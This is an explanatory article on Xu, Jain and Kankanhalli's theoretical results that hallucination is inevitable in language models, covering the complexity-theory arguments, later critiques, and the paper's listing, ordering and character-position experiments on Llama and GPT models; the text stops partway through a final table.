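# Ziwei Xu's results on hallucination in time-limited language models, and the tests of them

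## What does the paper claim, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a program that replies to a prompt by continuing the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It hallucinates when its reply sounds plausible but is false or makes no sense. Researchers have traced hallucination to bad training data, the training procedure and the way a model picks its next token, and they have reduced it with methods such as letting the model look things up. It is harder to tell whether it can be eliminated, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treated this question mathematically and concluded that hallucination cannot be removed completely.

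Their argument has two parts. The general part covers every language model that a computer could run. The other covers models that work within a limited running time, which they say include all existing ones, and here they identify particular tasks that those models must get wrong. They also tested Llama models from Meta and GPT models from OpenAI.

All three authors were at the National University of Singapore when the paper appeared. Sanjay Jain is a theorist, and the university lists inductive inference and complexity theory among his main interests. Inductive inference is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from a stream of examples, and the paper's general theorem comes from that field. According to the university, Mohan Kankanhalli directs its AI institute and works on computer vision and trustworthy AI. Ziwei Xu completed a doctorate under Kankanhalli in 2023, stayed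 on as a postdoctoral researcher, and works mainly on combining symbolic and formal methods with machine learning.

The first version of the paper dates from January 2024 and the revised version from February 2025, and the differences affect what one can cite it for. The first version has a numbered corollary listing four problems on which time-limited models must fail, and a main-text section on an experiment on listing strings. The revision replaces the corollary with a table of problems in the discussion, with a column for any unproved assumption, and moves the experiment to an appendix. It also moves a theorem about orderings from an appendix to the main text.

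The main claim also became narrower. The first abstract says that language models will "always hallucinate", while the revised one says that they will "inevitably hallucinate if used as general problem solvers". The first version's practical advice opens by stating that all language models will hallucinate, and the revision limits this to models that learn only from pairs of inputs and outputs. The limit matters because a model with a search engine or a calculator gets information about the right answer in another way. Both versions acknowledge that the general theorem does not cover such a model.

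### Models as functions from strings to strings

Because philosophers and linguists have no agreed formal account of meaning in the real world, Xu and colleagues define correctness only within a "formal world", where it can be exact. Everything in this world is a string, a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed alphabet. A ground truth function, f, assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every input string s. The function must be computable, which means that some program can work out f(s) in a finite number of steps, even if nobody has written that program.

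In one of the paper's examples, the question is what the binary numbers 10001 and 10110 add up to, and f returns 100111 (in decimal, 17 + 22 = 39). The question and its answer form one training pair. The model is trained on a stream of such pairs, which can be as long as one likes and contains no mistakes.

The model, h, is also a function from strings to strings. Xu and colleagues require only that it return some output for every input after finitely many steps. Their definition leaves out the number of parameters, the network's design and the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. They describe training as a series of states, where h₀ is the model before any training, h₁ is the model after one pair, and hₙ is the model after n pairs. People use the state reached when training stops.

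These assumptions favor the model. It has unlimited clean data and unlimited training time, and it can use any learning method that a computer can carry out. If even this model must make errors, a real one can do no better on the same terms. The setting is stricter than real life in one respect, because f(s) is the only correct output. If f(s) is a bare number, a model that replies "The sum is 100111" has formally made an error. This doesn't matter for yes-or-no questions or other tasks with a fixed answer format, but it suits open questions poorly because they usually have many acceptable replies. The revision lists among its limitations that its ground truth is deterministic and that it offers little from a probabilistic point of view.

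### Hallucination as a mismatch

In the first version, a model h hallucinates with respect to f if h(s) ≠ f(s) for at least one of the infinitely many inputs s. In the revised definition, h hallucinates with respect to f if, in every one of its training states, it answers at least one input incorrectly. That input may differ from state to state.

The two definitions give different results in an example adapted from an appendix to the revision. The function f returns "1" for three strings and "0" for all others, and the model remembers its training pairs and answers "0" to anything new. When training has covered only one of the three strings, the model is wrong about the other two, so in that state it hallucinates by the first definition. Once training has covered all three, the model agrees with f everywhere. Because at least one of its states is free of error, the model does not hallucinate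 with respect to f by the revised definition. The change makes the definition match the theorems, which in both versions concern every training state. In both versions, a model also "hallucinates on" a single input when its answer differs from f's.

Neither definition mentions facts, sources or invention. A dropped carry in a long addition, a list with one entry missing and an invented court case all count as hallucination. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, with their definition, hallucination is "no longer related to correctness or factualness in the real world". A proof that a model must hallucinate in this sense therefore doesn't show that it must ever make anything up, though readers who have the everyday meaning in mind will probably take the title as a claim about made-up facts.

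Two of the three authors have since used finer categories. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) classifies the errors models make while working through a problem step by step. If a model lists only some of the valid permutations, the paper calls the error a "procedure omission", which it attributes to missing plans or a lack of rules for backtracking. It uses "hallucination" when a model refers to characters that a string does not contain. Both errors are hallucinations under the 2024 definition.

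Under a literal reading of the definition, a refusal such as "I don't know" counts as a mismatch because it differs from f(s). In the revision, however, a model that never answers never hallucinates. The result there applies to models that eventually answer some question from outside their training data, however many questions they decline first.

### The general theorem

For any computable model, there is a computable ground truth function f that the model cannot learn, and the proof constructs f from the model's own answers. All possible inputs are listed as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The correct output for s₀ can be any string except the untrained model's reply. The correct output for s₁ can be any string that differs from the model's replies before and after training on the first pair. In general, f(sₙ) differs from the replies of all the states h₀ to hₙ, where hᵢ is the model after training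 on the first i pairs. A computer can run the model, so it can also compute f, which makes f a legitimate ground truth function. After training on the first n pairs, the model is wrong about every input it has not seen. This technique, called diagonalization, goes back to Georg Cantor, who used it in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof does not depend on the model's inner workings, so the result holds for any architecture, training method or prompt, and no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

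The function in this proof is constructed for one model, and another program, the one just described, computes it correctly. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. That step is sound for showing that an error exists, but it doesn't show how often a model errs on the questions people actually ask. A later paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts that hallucinations are inevitable but disputes the importance of that result.

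### Running time, bounds and NP-completeness

The claims about time-limited models rest on computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Theorists measure time by counting a program's elementary steps, usually in the worst case, and study how the count grows with the length of the input, n. A program runs in polynomial time if the count grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². It runs in exponential time if the count grows like 2ⁿ, which doubles whenever the input gets one symbol longer.

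| Input length n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

When n goes from 20 to 40, n² grows by a factor of four and 2ⁿ by a factor of about a million. A machine that runs a billion steps a second finishes 40² = 1,600 steps in less than two millionths of a second, but takes about 18 minutes to finish 2⁴⁰ steps. At n = 80, a program that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 38 million years.

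A polynomial can be larger than an exponential when the input is short. For example, n¹⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ for every n from 2 to 58, and smaller from 59 on. The terms "polynomial" and "exponential" describe how a function grows as the input gets longer, so they don't determine by themselves which function is larger at a particular length.

A bound on running time can be an upper bound or a lower bound. An upper bound, written with the letter O, is proved by giving a method that meets it. For example, a program can find the largest number in an unsorted list of n numbers by looking at each of them once, so the problem takes O(n) steps. A lower bound, written Ω, applies to every possible method, including undiscovered ones. Any method that skips an entry in the list might miss the largest number, so the problem also takes Ω(n) steps. Lower bounds are usually much harder to prove, and finding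 a slow method does not prove one, because a faster method may exist. Xu and colleagues mention the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Plain recursion takes exponential time to compute them, but a program that stores its earlier results needs only linear time. The first version of the paper gives O(2ᵐ) as the time for listing all strings of length m, and the revision replaces this with Ω(2ⁿ), where n is now the length. The correction was needed because an upper bound cannot show that a fast model must fail.

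For many important problems, nobody has proved a strong enough lower bound, and the best available evidence of difficulty is indirect. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. A program can check a coloured map of 40 countries by going along the borders one by one. Finding a valid colouring by trying them all could mean going through 3⁴⁰ candidates, about 12 quintillion. Faster methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every map.

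Map colouring is also NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a program can translate any other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield such a method for every problem in NP, making P and NP the same class. Most theorists believe that they are different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard the conjecture that P is strictly smaller than NP as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. It remains unproved, so any claim that a polynomial-time model must fail on an NP-complete problem depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

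### From an artificial function to named tasks

Xu and colleagues can choose the task before they look at any models, so the ground truth function is the same for all of them. Their examples include listing every string of a given length and deciding whether some of a set of integers add up to a target. If every program that computes the function needs more than polynomial time, a model that always finishes in polynomial time cannot reproduce it, however much it is trained.

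The results for time-limited models require more assumptions than the general theorem. They require a limit on the model's running time and, for each task, either a proved lower bound or the assumption that P ≠ NP. However, they make testable predictions. Testing a model against the function from the general proof would be pointless, because the proof constructs that function to contradict the model's own replies. When the task is to list strings, the correct answer does not depend on the model, and a few lines of code can grade the reply.

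## Why must a model with limited running time fail on some tasks?

Suppose that every program that computes f needs more than polynomial time, while a model h always finishes in polynomial time. If h gave the correct output for every input, it would be a polynomial-time program for f, which cannot exist. So h must be wrong on some inputs, and in fact on infinitely many. If it were wrong on only finitely many inputs, say 500, a programmer could put the 500 correct answers in a table, check each input against the table first and run h on everything else. That combination would compute f in polynomial time, which is impossible.

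More training doesn't help, because every training state of the model is also a polynomial-time program. According to Xu and colleagues, adding layers or combining models doesn't help either, because a polynomial-time model with more layers is still a polynomial-time model, and a group of models working together counts as one model.

### The tasks in the paper's table

The revised version lists these tasks for polynomial-time models:

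| Task | What f returns | Why a polynomial-time model must fail | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing all strings of length n over two characters | The complete list | Needs Ω(2ⁿ) time | None |
| Presburger arithmetic | "Yes" if a statement is provable, otherwise "no" | Needs Ω(2^(2^(cn))) time for some c > 0 | None |
| Subset sum | "Yes" if some of n integers add up to a target | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
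| Boolean satisfiability | "Yes" if some choice of true and false for n variables makes a formula true | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Propositional entailment | "Yes" if one formula is true whenever another is | co-NP-complete | P ≠ NP |

The bound for the listing task follows from the length of the answer alone. Two characters form 2ⁿ strings of length n, and a program needs at least one step for each character it writes. At n = 20, the list has 1,048,576 strings and 20,971,520 characters, not counting commas or spaces. Finding the next string is easy, since it amounts to counting upward in binary with "a" for 0 and "b" for 1.

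Presburger arithmetic, which Mojżesz Presburger described in 1929, is a language for statements about the natural numbers. It has addition, order, the logical words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number", but it cannot multiply one variable by another. It can express, for example, that every number is even or odd: for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1. A program can decide whether any such statement is provable, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every program for this takes at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps in the worst case on statements of length n, for some positive constant c. If c were 0.1, the bound would be about 4 billion steps at n = 50 and a number with 309 digits at n = 100. A model that runs in polynomial time, or even in time 2ⁿ, must therefore fail on some statements. The difficulty is in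 working out the answer, since the answer itself is a single word. A model that flips a coin will still be right half the time.

In the first version, Xu and colleagues gave upper bounds for both listing and Presburger arithmetic. Such bounds don't show that a task is hard, because they also hold for easy tasks. For example, reversing a string of m characters takes O(m) time, so it also takes O(2ᵐ) time. The conclusion was still correct because the lower bounds hold, and Fischer and Rabin had proved the one for Presburger arithmetic fifty years earlier.

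Nobody has proved a suitable lower bound for the other three tasks. A small subset-sum question is whether some of the numbers 3, 7, 12 and 20 add up to 22 (3, 7 and 12 do). Trying every subset of n integers means checking 2ⁿ sums, but a program can often avoid that by recording which totals it can reach. For example, 100 positive integers below 1,000 have fewer than 100,000 different totals. Hard cases need many very large integers, so a typical subset-sum question in a prompt is not hard.

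Propositional entailment is co-NP-complete, which means that "no" answers have short proofs. To prove that one formula does not entail another, it is enough to give one assignment of true and false to their variables that makes the first formula true and the second false. A polynomial-time method for this task would also prove that P = NP, which was still an open question in December 2026.

The table also has rows for all computable models. One is entailment in first-order logic. No program can decide it for every input, so its f is not computable and lies outside the formal world that the paper defines.

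### Does every model run in polynomial time?

Xu and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that all existing models run in polynomial time. This is true of generating a single token with a transformer, the network design behind most current models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer compares tokens with the tokens before them, so N tokens require at most about N² comparisons per layer.

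The time needed for a whole reply also depends on how many tokens the model writes. According to an appendix to the paper, generation stops after a fixed number of tokens or when the model produces a special stopping token. If the number of output tokens is at most polynomial in the length of the prompt, the total time is polynomial too. If only the stopping token ends a reply, the reply could run to 2ⁿ tokens or more, and the premise that the model runs in polynomial time fails.

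The transformer design doesn't rule out the listing task if there is no output cap. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a transformer with no limit on its intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Given enough time, such a transformer could write out the list for any n by counting upward in binary.

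Real models do have caps. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account, is large but fixed, at 256,000 tokens for example. Even if a model could write each 20-character string as a single token, a window of that size would hold about a quarter of the list for n = 20, and a window of one million tokens would still be 48,576 strings short.

This follows from counting alone, without complexity theory. Strictly speaking, complexity theory doesn't apply to a model with a fixed context window, because such a model accepts only finitely many prompts and a large enough table could hold all the correct answers. The theoretical argument is about an idealized model that accepts prompts of any length but whose output length grows only polynomially with the length of the prompt.

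### How much a chain of thought can compute

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how much these steps extend what a transformer can compute. In their setting, a transformer reads n tokens, writes t(n) intermediate tokens and then answers yes or no. They proved that t(n) intermediate tokens are enough to solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in t(n) steps, for t(n) up to a polynomial. They also proved that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

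To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer uses one token per step to record the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along its tape. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, then searches for the latest token that records a symbol written there. When a Turing machine simulates the transformer instead, the number of look-ups is at most (n + t(n))², because the transformer processes n + t(n) tokens and looks back at no more than n + t(n) tokens for each one.

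These transformers solve exactly the problems in P when they can generate a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. This makes the argument of Xu and colleagues precise for yes-or-no tasks. A transformer with a polynomial token budget cannot decide Presburger arithmetic, and it can decide satisfiability only if P = NP. The result also means that for every problem in P, some transformer answers every input correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this does not show that training would produce that transformer. They also let arithmetic precision grow with the length of the text, whereas real models compute with a fixed number of bits.

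In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that raising any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens to r(n)^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable, however small ε is. For example, some problem is solvable with about n^2.02 tokens but not with about n². Earlier simulations had established this only for an increase from r(n) to r(n)⁹. The proof lengthens inputs with filler symbols to show that if two neighbouring budgets allowed the same problems to be solved, so would budgets further and further apart, eventually contradicting the earlier result. A model with a fixed polynomial budget, such as n² tokens, must therefore fail even on some tasks in P.

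### An argument from the cost of a single step

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set the limit much lower. They start from the number of operations in the transformer's basic step, about N²·d, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. On their system, a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt, whatever it asked. They argue that a model cannot do a task that takes more than N²·d steps. Their theorem is that a model will unavoidably hallucinate if the prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N. Their examples include listing strings, multiplying matrices and checking by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which means comparing about 10¹⁷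 routes.

However, N²·d is the amount of computation needed to produce one token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens repeats this process 1,000 times, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such repetition adds computing power. The amount of computation in one step therefore does not set such a limit on what a long reply can compute.

The matrix example doesn't work even if the model takes only one step. Two 100-by-100 matrices put 20,000 numbers into the prompt, so N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications. The theorem also uses O where it needs Ω, as the first version of Xu and colleagues' paper did.

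Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, escape the limit. They offer this as an intuition, with a rigorous analysis to follow, and give two reasons. The first is that the basic operation still takes the same amount of computation, which again ignores that the model repeats the operation. The second is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. The second reason is sound, but it depends on the output cap, not on the computation per step.

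### The theorem on orderings

The revised paper's Theorem 4 concerns linear orders, such as alphabetical order or a ranking of films. In a linear order, one of any two different strings comes before the other, and if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z. According to the theorem, every computable model keeps making mistakes about some computable order, however many examples it has seen.

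The proof builds the order in stages, two strings at a time. At stage n, the model has trained on the correct answers to all questions about the strings s₀ to s₂ₙ₋₁ (at stage 0 it has seen nothing). It must then answer whether s₂ₙ₊₁ < s₂ₙ, where s₂ₙ and s₂ₙ₊₁ are the next two strings.

- If the model answers "yes", the proof puts s₂ₙ before s₂ₙ₊₁, which makes "no" the correct answer.
- If the model answers "no", the proof puts s₂ₙ₊₁ before s₂ₙ, which makes "yes" the correct answer.

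Either way, both new strings go after all the earlier ones. The model then trains on the enlarged order, and the next stage begins. With made-up answers, the first three stages might go like this:

| Stage | Question | Model's answer | Order so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is s₁ < s₀? | Yes | s₀ < s₁ |
| 1 | Is s₃ < s₂? | No | s₀ < s₁ < s₃ < s₂ |
| 2 | Is s₅ < s₄? | Yes | s₀ < s₁ < s₃ < s₂ < s₄ < s₅ |

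As in the general theorem, a program can compute the ground truth by running the model. The order is the original sequence with some neighbouring pairs swapped. Each new pair breaks whatever pattern the model finds in the earlier pairs. The order may still be easy for a different model. For instance, if the first model always answers "yes", the order is s₀ < s₁ < s₂ and so on.

The theorem holds for all computable models and does not depend on time limits. A model with a million years to answer each question would fail in the same way, because the proof defines the order based on the model's answer, so that the answer is wrong. This is the same diagonalization used in the general theorem, applied to orderings.

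An appendix adds a theorem, also independent of time limits, about the order as a whole. The model has to say whether the order looks like the natural numbers, which have a first element, or like the integers, which run on in both directions. At each stage, the proof adds two new strings to the order. If the model says "natural numbers", one goes before all the earlier strings and the other after them. If it says "integers", both go at the end. If the model says "natural numbers" infinitely often, the order has no first element, so all those answers are wrong. If it says so only finitely often, the order does have a first element, so all its "integers" answers are wrong.

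### What "must fail" leaves open

A lower bound on running time concerns the worst inputs of each length, which people may rarely ask about. Suppose half of all listing requests are for strings of length 1, a quarter for length 2, an eighth for length 3 and so on. A model that succeeds up to length 20 and fails on everything longer would fail on infinitely many possible requests, but on only about one in a million of those it received.

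*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves that enough training data will almost certainly bring a model's error rate below any chosen level above zero. The proof assumes that prompts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and that the training prompts come from the same distribution and are each paired with an acceptable answer. It uses a program that only memorizes, returning the stored answer if a prompt was in its training data and an empty reply otherwise. Very long prompts are rare, so with enough data, nearly every prompt the program receives will already have been in its training data.

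"Enough" can be an absurdly large amount, as the paper acknowledges. An alphabet of 27 characters gives more than 10²⁸ possible prompts of length 20. The result shows that a model that makes infinitely many errors need not make them often, but it gives no useful estimate of how often a real model errs. The result is also directed at the diagonal argument, and the paper's conclusion still allows that computational complexity could cause hallucination in practice.

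The revision does not count refusals as hallucinations, which matters more for named tasks than for the general theorem. The diagonal construction can define f to contradict the first answer a model gives to an unseen question, but when the task is to list strings, f is fixed in advance. A model could write out the list for every n up to 10, reply "I don't know" for anything longer, and never give a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) dispute that hallucination is inevitable with a similar example, a system that has a database of answers and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The proofs therefore show that a time-limited model will fail to give some correct answers, but it can refuse instead of giving wrong ones.

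The general theorem does not cover models with outside tools, because the tools can supply extra information about f. Extra information does not overcome a time limit, though, since a system that runs in polynomial time, tools included, still cannot complete the listing task for every n. A tool helps if it can run longer than the model. For example, a code interpreter can write all 1,048,576 strings of length 20 to a file within seconds. At n = 80, the list would have about 10²⁶ characters, far more than any computer could store.

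## What were the models asked to do, and what did they get wrong?

Xu and colleagues tested models on three tasks. The listing task comes from their table of problems that time-limited models must get wrong, and the ordering task accompanies the theorem on orderings. The character-position task, which asks for the fifth character of a string, for example, was included as an example of something a model can learn.

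The first version covers Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The revision adds GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, also with 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues ran Llama 3 compressed to four bits per parameter. A model of this size takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 at four, so Llama 3 ran on one graphics processor while Llama 2 used four. This much compression can make a model somewhat less accurate, and the paper has no results for the uncompressed Llama 3. The tests took place between November 2023 and January 2024 according to the first version, and between December 2023 and May 2024 according to the revision.

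Xu and colleagues did not train the models further for these tasks (fine-tuning), so everything the models learned about a task came from the prompt. The revision lists the lack of fine-tuning as a limitation.

All the tests used the same opening instructions, which Xu and colleagues adapted from a prompt that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, wrote for Llama 2. The instructions describe a helpful and honest assistant that should not give false information when it doesn't know an answer. They end with "Always answer directly. Do not respond with a script or any approximation." Without this ending, a model might describe the list of strings in general terms or write a short program that prints it. Asking for a direct answer also discourages a model from writing out its reasoning first.

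Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Each model therefore had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one was entirely correct. This rule is generous, since a model that succeeds on half of its attempts would pass seven times out of eight. But a failure doesn't prove that a model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would still fail all three about half the time.

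### Listing every string

For strings of length two, the prompt asks for all strings of two characters that contain only "a" and "b", and adds "Do not miss a single string." A reply passed if it contained every string of the requested length and nothing else. Order and repetition did not matter, so "aa, ab, ba, bb, ab" was a valid answer. (The sample solution in both versions of the paper, "bb, ba, ab, bb", would have failed, because it has "bb" twice and leaves out "aa".)

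Xu and colleagues tested lengths from one to seven with two letters and from one to five with three letters. These are the longest lengths that each model passed:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Letters a, b | Letters a, b, c | Most strings in a correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4,096 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 8,000 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,385 | 5 | 3 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 8,192 | 6 | 4 | 81 |
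| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 6 | 5 | 243 |

Llama 2 already failed at length three, where the complete answer is "aaa, aab, aba, abb, baa, bab, bba, bbb". No model passed at length seven, where the answer has 128 strings and 896 characters, or 1,150 characters with a comma and a space between strings. Even at one token per character, the list would fit easily into the smallest context window in the table. Xu and colleagues call it surprising that the models failed on such short answers.

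GPT-4 Turbo's best result was listing all 243 strings of length five over "a", "b" and "c", but it failed when Xu and colleagues gave it the same task with "x", "y" and "z". They report no such check for any other pass, so the models might also fail some of those tasks with different letters. The failure with "x", "y" and "z" is the only one they report for GPT-4 Turbo with three letters, because their three-letter results stop at length five.

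The models sometimes produced a longer list but failed on a shorter one. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 243 strings of length five over three letters, a total of 1,215 characters, but could not list the 128 strings of length seven over two letters. Llama 3 listed the 27 strings of length three over three letters but failed on the 16 strings of length four over two letters. With only three attempts per task, this could be chance.

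Xu and colleagues wrote that neither the number of parameters nor the size of the context window made a significant difference, and that the models were "equally poor". The revised paper kept that sentence from the first version after adding two models, but it is hard to reconcile with the results. GPT-4 Turbo's longest correct list has about 60 times as many strings as Llama 2's. The gap looks smaller when measured by string length, which rises from two to six characters with a two-letter alphabet, because each extra character doubles the list.

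The narrower point about context windows is better supported. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 even though its context window is half as large, and GPT-4 Turbo got no further than GPT-4 with two letters, although its window is more than 15 times as large. The results provide little evidence about the effect of the number of parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 have the same number but performed differently, and OpenAI has not disclosed the number for GPT-4.

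### Judging a disguised order

In the ordering task, a model has to work out which of two numbers is smaller without being told that they are numbers. Xu and colleagues wrote the numbers in binary, with "b" for 0 and "a" for 1, and used "$" for "less than". They wanted to prevent the models from reciting facts about numbers from their training data. The numbers from 0 to 8 look like this:

| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
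|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | ab | aa | abb | aba | aab | aaa | abbb |

The prompt introduces "$" as a relation between strings and gives three rules:

- If x$y is true, then y$x is false.
- If x$y and y$z are both true, then x$z is true (transitivity).
- x$x is always false.

A list of true statements follows, beginning with b$a, a$ab and ab$aa, which mean 0 < 1, 1 < 2 and 2 < 3. The model then has to judge a new statement "true", "false" or "unknown".

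Suppose the statement is b$ab. It is not among the examples, but b$a and a$ab are, so b$ab is true by transitivity. The reverse statement, ab$b, must be false. Strings that are further apart need a longer chain of examples. If all the examples link neighbouring numbers, as the ones printed in the paper do, deriving b$abbb (from 0 to 8) takes eight examples and seven uses of transitivity.

Xu and colleagues used two sizes of the task, with examples covering the numbers up to 8 or up to 16. They write the task as ω(m), where m is the largest number in the examples. In the first version, they write it as Ω(m), which is easy to confuse with the symbol for a lower bound. At each size, they tested pairs of strings that both appear in the examples and, separately, pairs in which at least one string does not. For each kind of pair, they drew five at random and asked about both directions, x$y and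 y$x, for ten statements in total. An attempt counted as correct only if the model got all ten right.

The rules always determine the answer when both strings appear in the examples, but not when a string is new. If the examples only go up to 8, the prompt doesn't determine whether abbb$abba is true. A model could recognize it as 8 < 9 if it guessed that the strings are binary numbers, but the examples would also fit other orders. Xu and colleagues therefore also accepted "unknown" for pairs with a new string, but only if the model gave that answer for all ten statements. A model that judged nine statements correctly and answered "unknown" to the other would fail, while a program that always replied "unknown" would pass.

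All five models failed in both cases and at both sizes. According to Xu and colleagues, the models could not use transitivity when both strings appeared in the examples. When a string was new, the models tended to contradict themselves, for example by answering "unknown" to x$y and "true" to y$x, although under the first rule x$y is false if y$x is true. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is deficient.

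The description of the errors is more informative than the failures themselves, because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each statement correctly with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, would get all ten right on about 11 percent of its attempts and would fail three attempts in a row about 71 percent of the time. A model that guessed "true" or "false" at random would almost always fail too. The paper doesn't report how many statements were judged correctly, which would help distinguish the two models.

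### Returning one character

The character-position task goes with a theorem about what models can learn. Xu and colleagues show that for any collection of computable functions that a program can list one after another, some model can learn every function in the collection from finitely many examples, after which it makes no errors. One such model goes through the list and answers according to the first function that fits all its training pairs. Only finitely many wrong functions come before the right one, and each can be ruled out by one well-chosen example.

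Their example of a learnable function is R(m, n), which returns the n-th character of a string of m characters. In the string "kqzvtbmx", the fifth character is "t", which a program can find in five steps, however long the string is.

The models had to give the first, second or fifth character of random strings that were 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 characters long. For each position, they saw five random strings with the correct answers, then had to give the character at the same position in five new strings. An attempt was correct only if all five answers were. The examples were always 16 characters long, even when the new strings had 1,024, so the models had to apply what they had seen to much longer strings.

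| Model | First character | Second character | Fifth character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | All lengths | None | None |
| Llama 3 | All lengths | All lengths | 16 and 64 only |
| GPT-3.5 | All lengths | All lengths | None |
| GPT-4 | All lengths | All lengths | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | All lengths | All lengths | 16 and 64 only |

Every model could return the first character, and all except Llama 2 could return the second. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed to find the fifth even in strings of 16 characters, the same length as in the examples. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo found it in strings of 16 and 64 characters, but no model did in strings of 256 or more. The first version of the paper reported that all its models failed on the fifth character at every length. The revision limits this statement to strings of at least 256 characters, because the two newer models did better on shorter ones.

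The models also rank differently here than on the listing task. Llama 3 did as well as GPT-4 Turbo and better than GPT-4, although GPT-4 had listed all strings of length six over two letters and Llama 3 had stopped at length three.

Xu and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest two explanations, which could both be true. The training data may contain too few examples of counting and of finding positions in a string, or the models may fall short of what they could do in theory. Neither explanation involves a limit on running time.

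### What the results leave out

Xu and colleagues report only whether a model passed or failed each task, so a list missing one of 128 strings counts the same as a list that stops after ten. They don't say whether the faulty lists lacked strings, contained strings of the wrong length or stopped early. They also don't say how many of the three attempts succeeded when a model passed.

The listing results also don't distinguish refusals from wrong lists. The opening instructions allow a model not to answer if it doesn't know, but any reply without the complete list fails, including a refusal to write out 128 strings. Only the ordering task gives credit for "unknown", and only for pairs with a new string.

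The descriptions of the tests don't mention the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token) or any maximum length for replies. A low maximum could cut off a correct list.

In the first version, Xu and colleagues give the address of a GitHub repository with the code for the experiments, but the revision omits the address. They don't say whether the repository also includes the models' replies, which readers would need to count the missing strings or separate refusals from errors. The weights of both Llama models are public, so other researchers could repeat those tests and keep the replies.

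## Do the failures support the theory?

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that they "empirically validate" their claims about tasks that time-limited models must get wrong. The models did fail, but their failures support the theory only if the theory predicts them and other likely explanations don't.

### The listing test

The Ω(2ⁿ) lower bound on listing implies that every polynomial-time model fails from some length n onward, but it doesn't give that length, which could be 10 for one model and 100 for another. The bound therefore doesn't predict failure at n = 7, and a model that listed all 128 strings would not have contradicted it.

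A context window does set a definite limit, because the list has to fit in it. For the two-letter alphabet, the table compares the string length at which each model first failed with the length at which the list no longer fits in the model's window. The second length depends on how many tokens the list takes up, so the table gives it for one token per string and for one token per character, counting commas and spaces.

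| Model | First failure | Too long at one token per string | Too long at one token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 | 17 | 14 |

Each extra character doubles the number of strings in the list, so even the smallest gap in the table, from 7 to 10 characters for GPT-4, means eight times as many strings.

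GPT-4 Turbo's results also suggest that running time was not the cause. If the model had run out of steps, it should have failed on the list of 243 strings made from three letters before it failed on the shorter list of 128 strings made from two letters.

Xu and colleagues could have run a useful control by putting the 128 strings in the prompt and asking the models for them in reverse order, which takes a program very little time. If the models had failed at that too, the length of the answer would have been a better explanation than the complexity of the task.

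### Small errors that add up

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of getting each string wrong, independently of the others. It then writes a perfect list of k strings with probability 0.98ᵏ, and at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.98ᵏ)³.

| Strings in the list | Perfect on one attempt | Perfect on at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72% | 98% |
| 32 | 52% | 89% |
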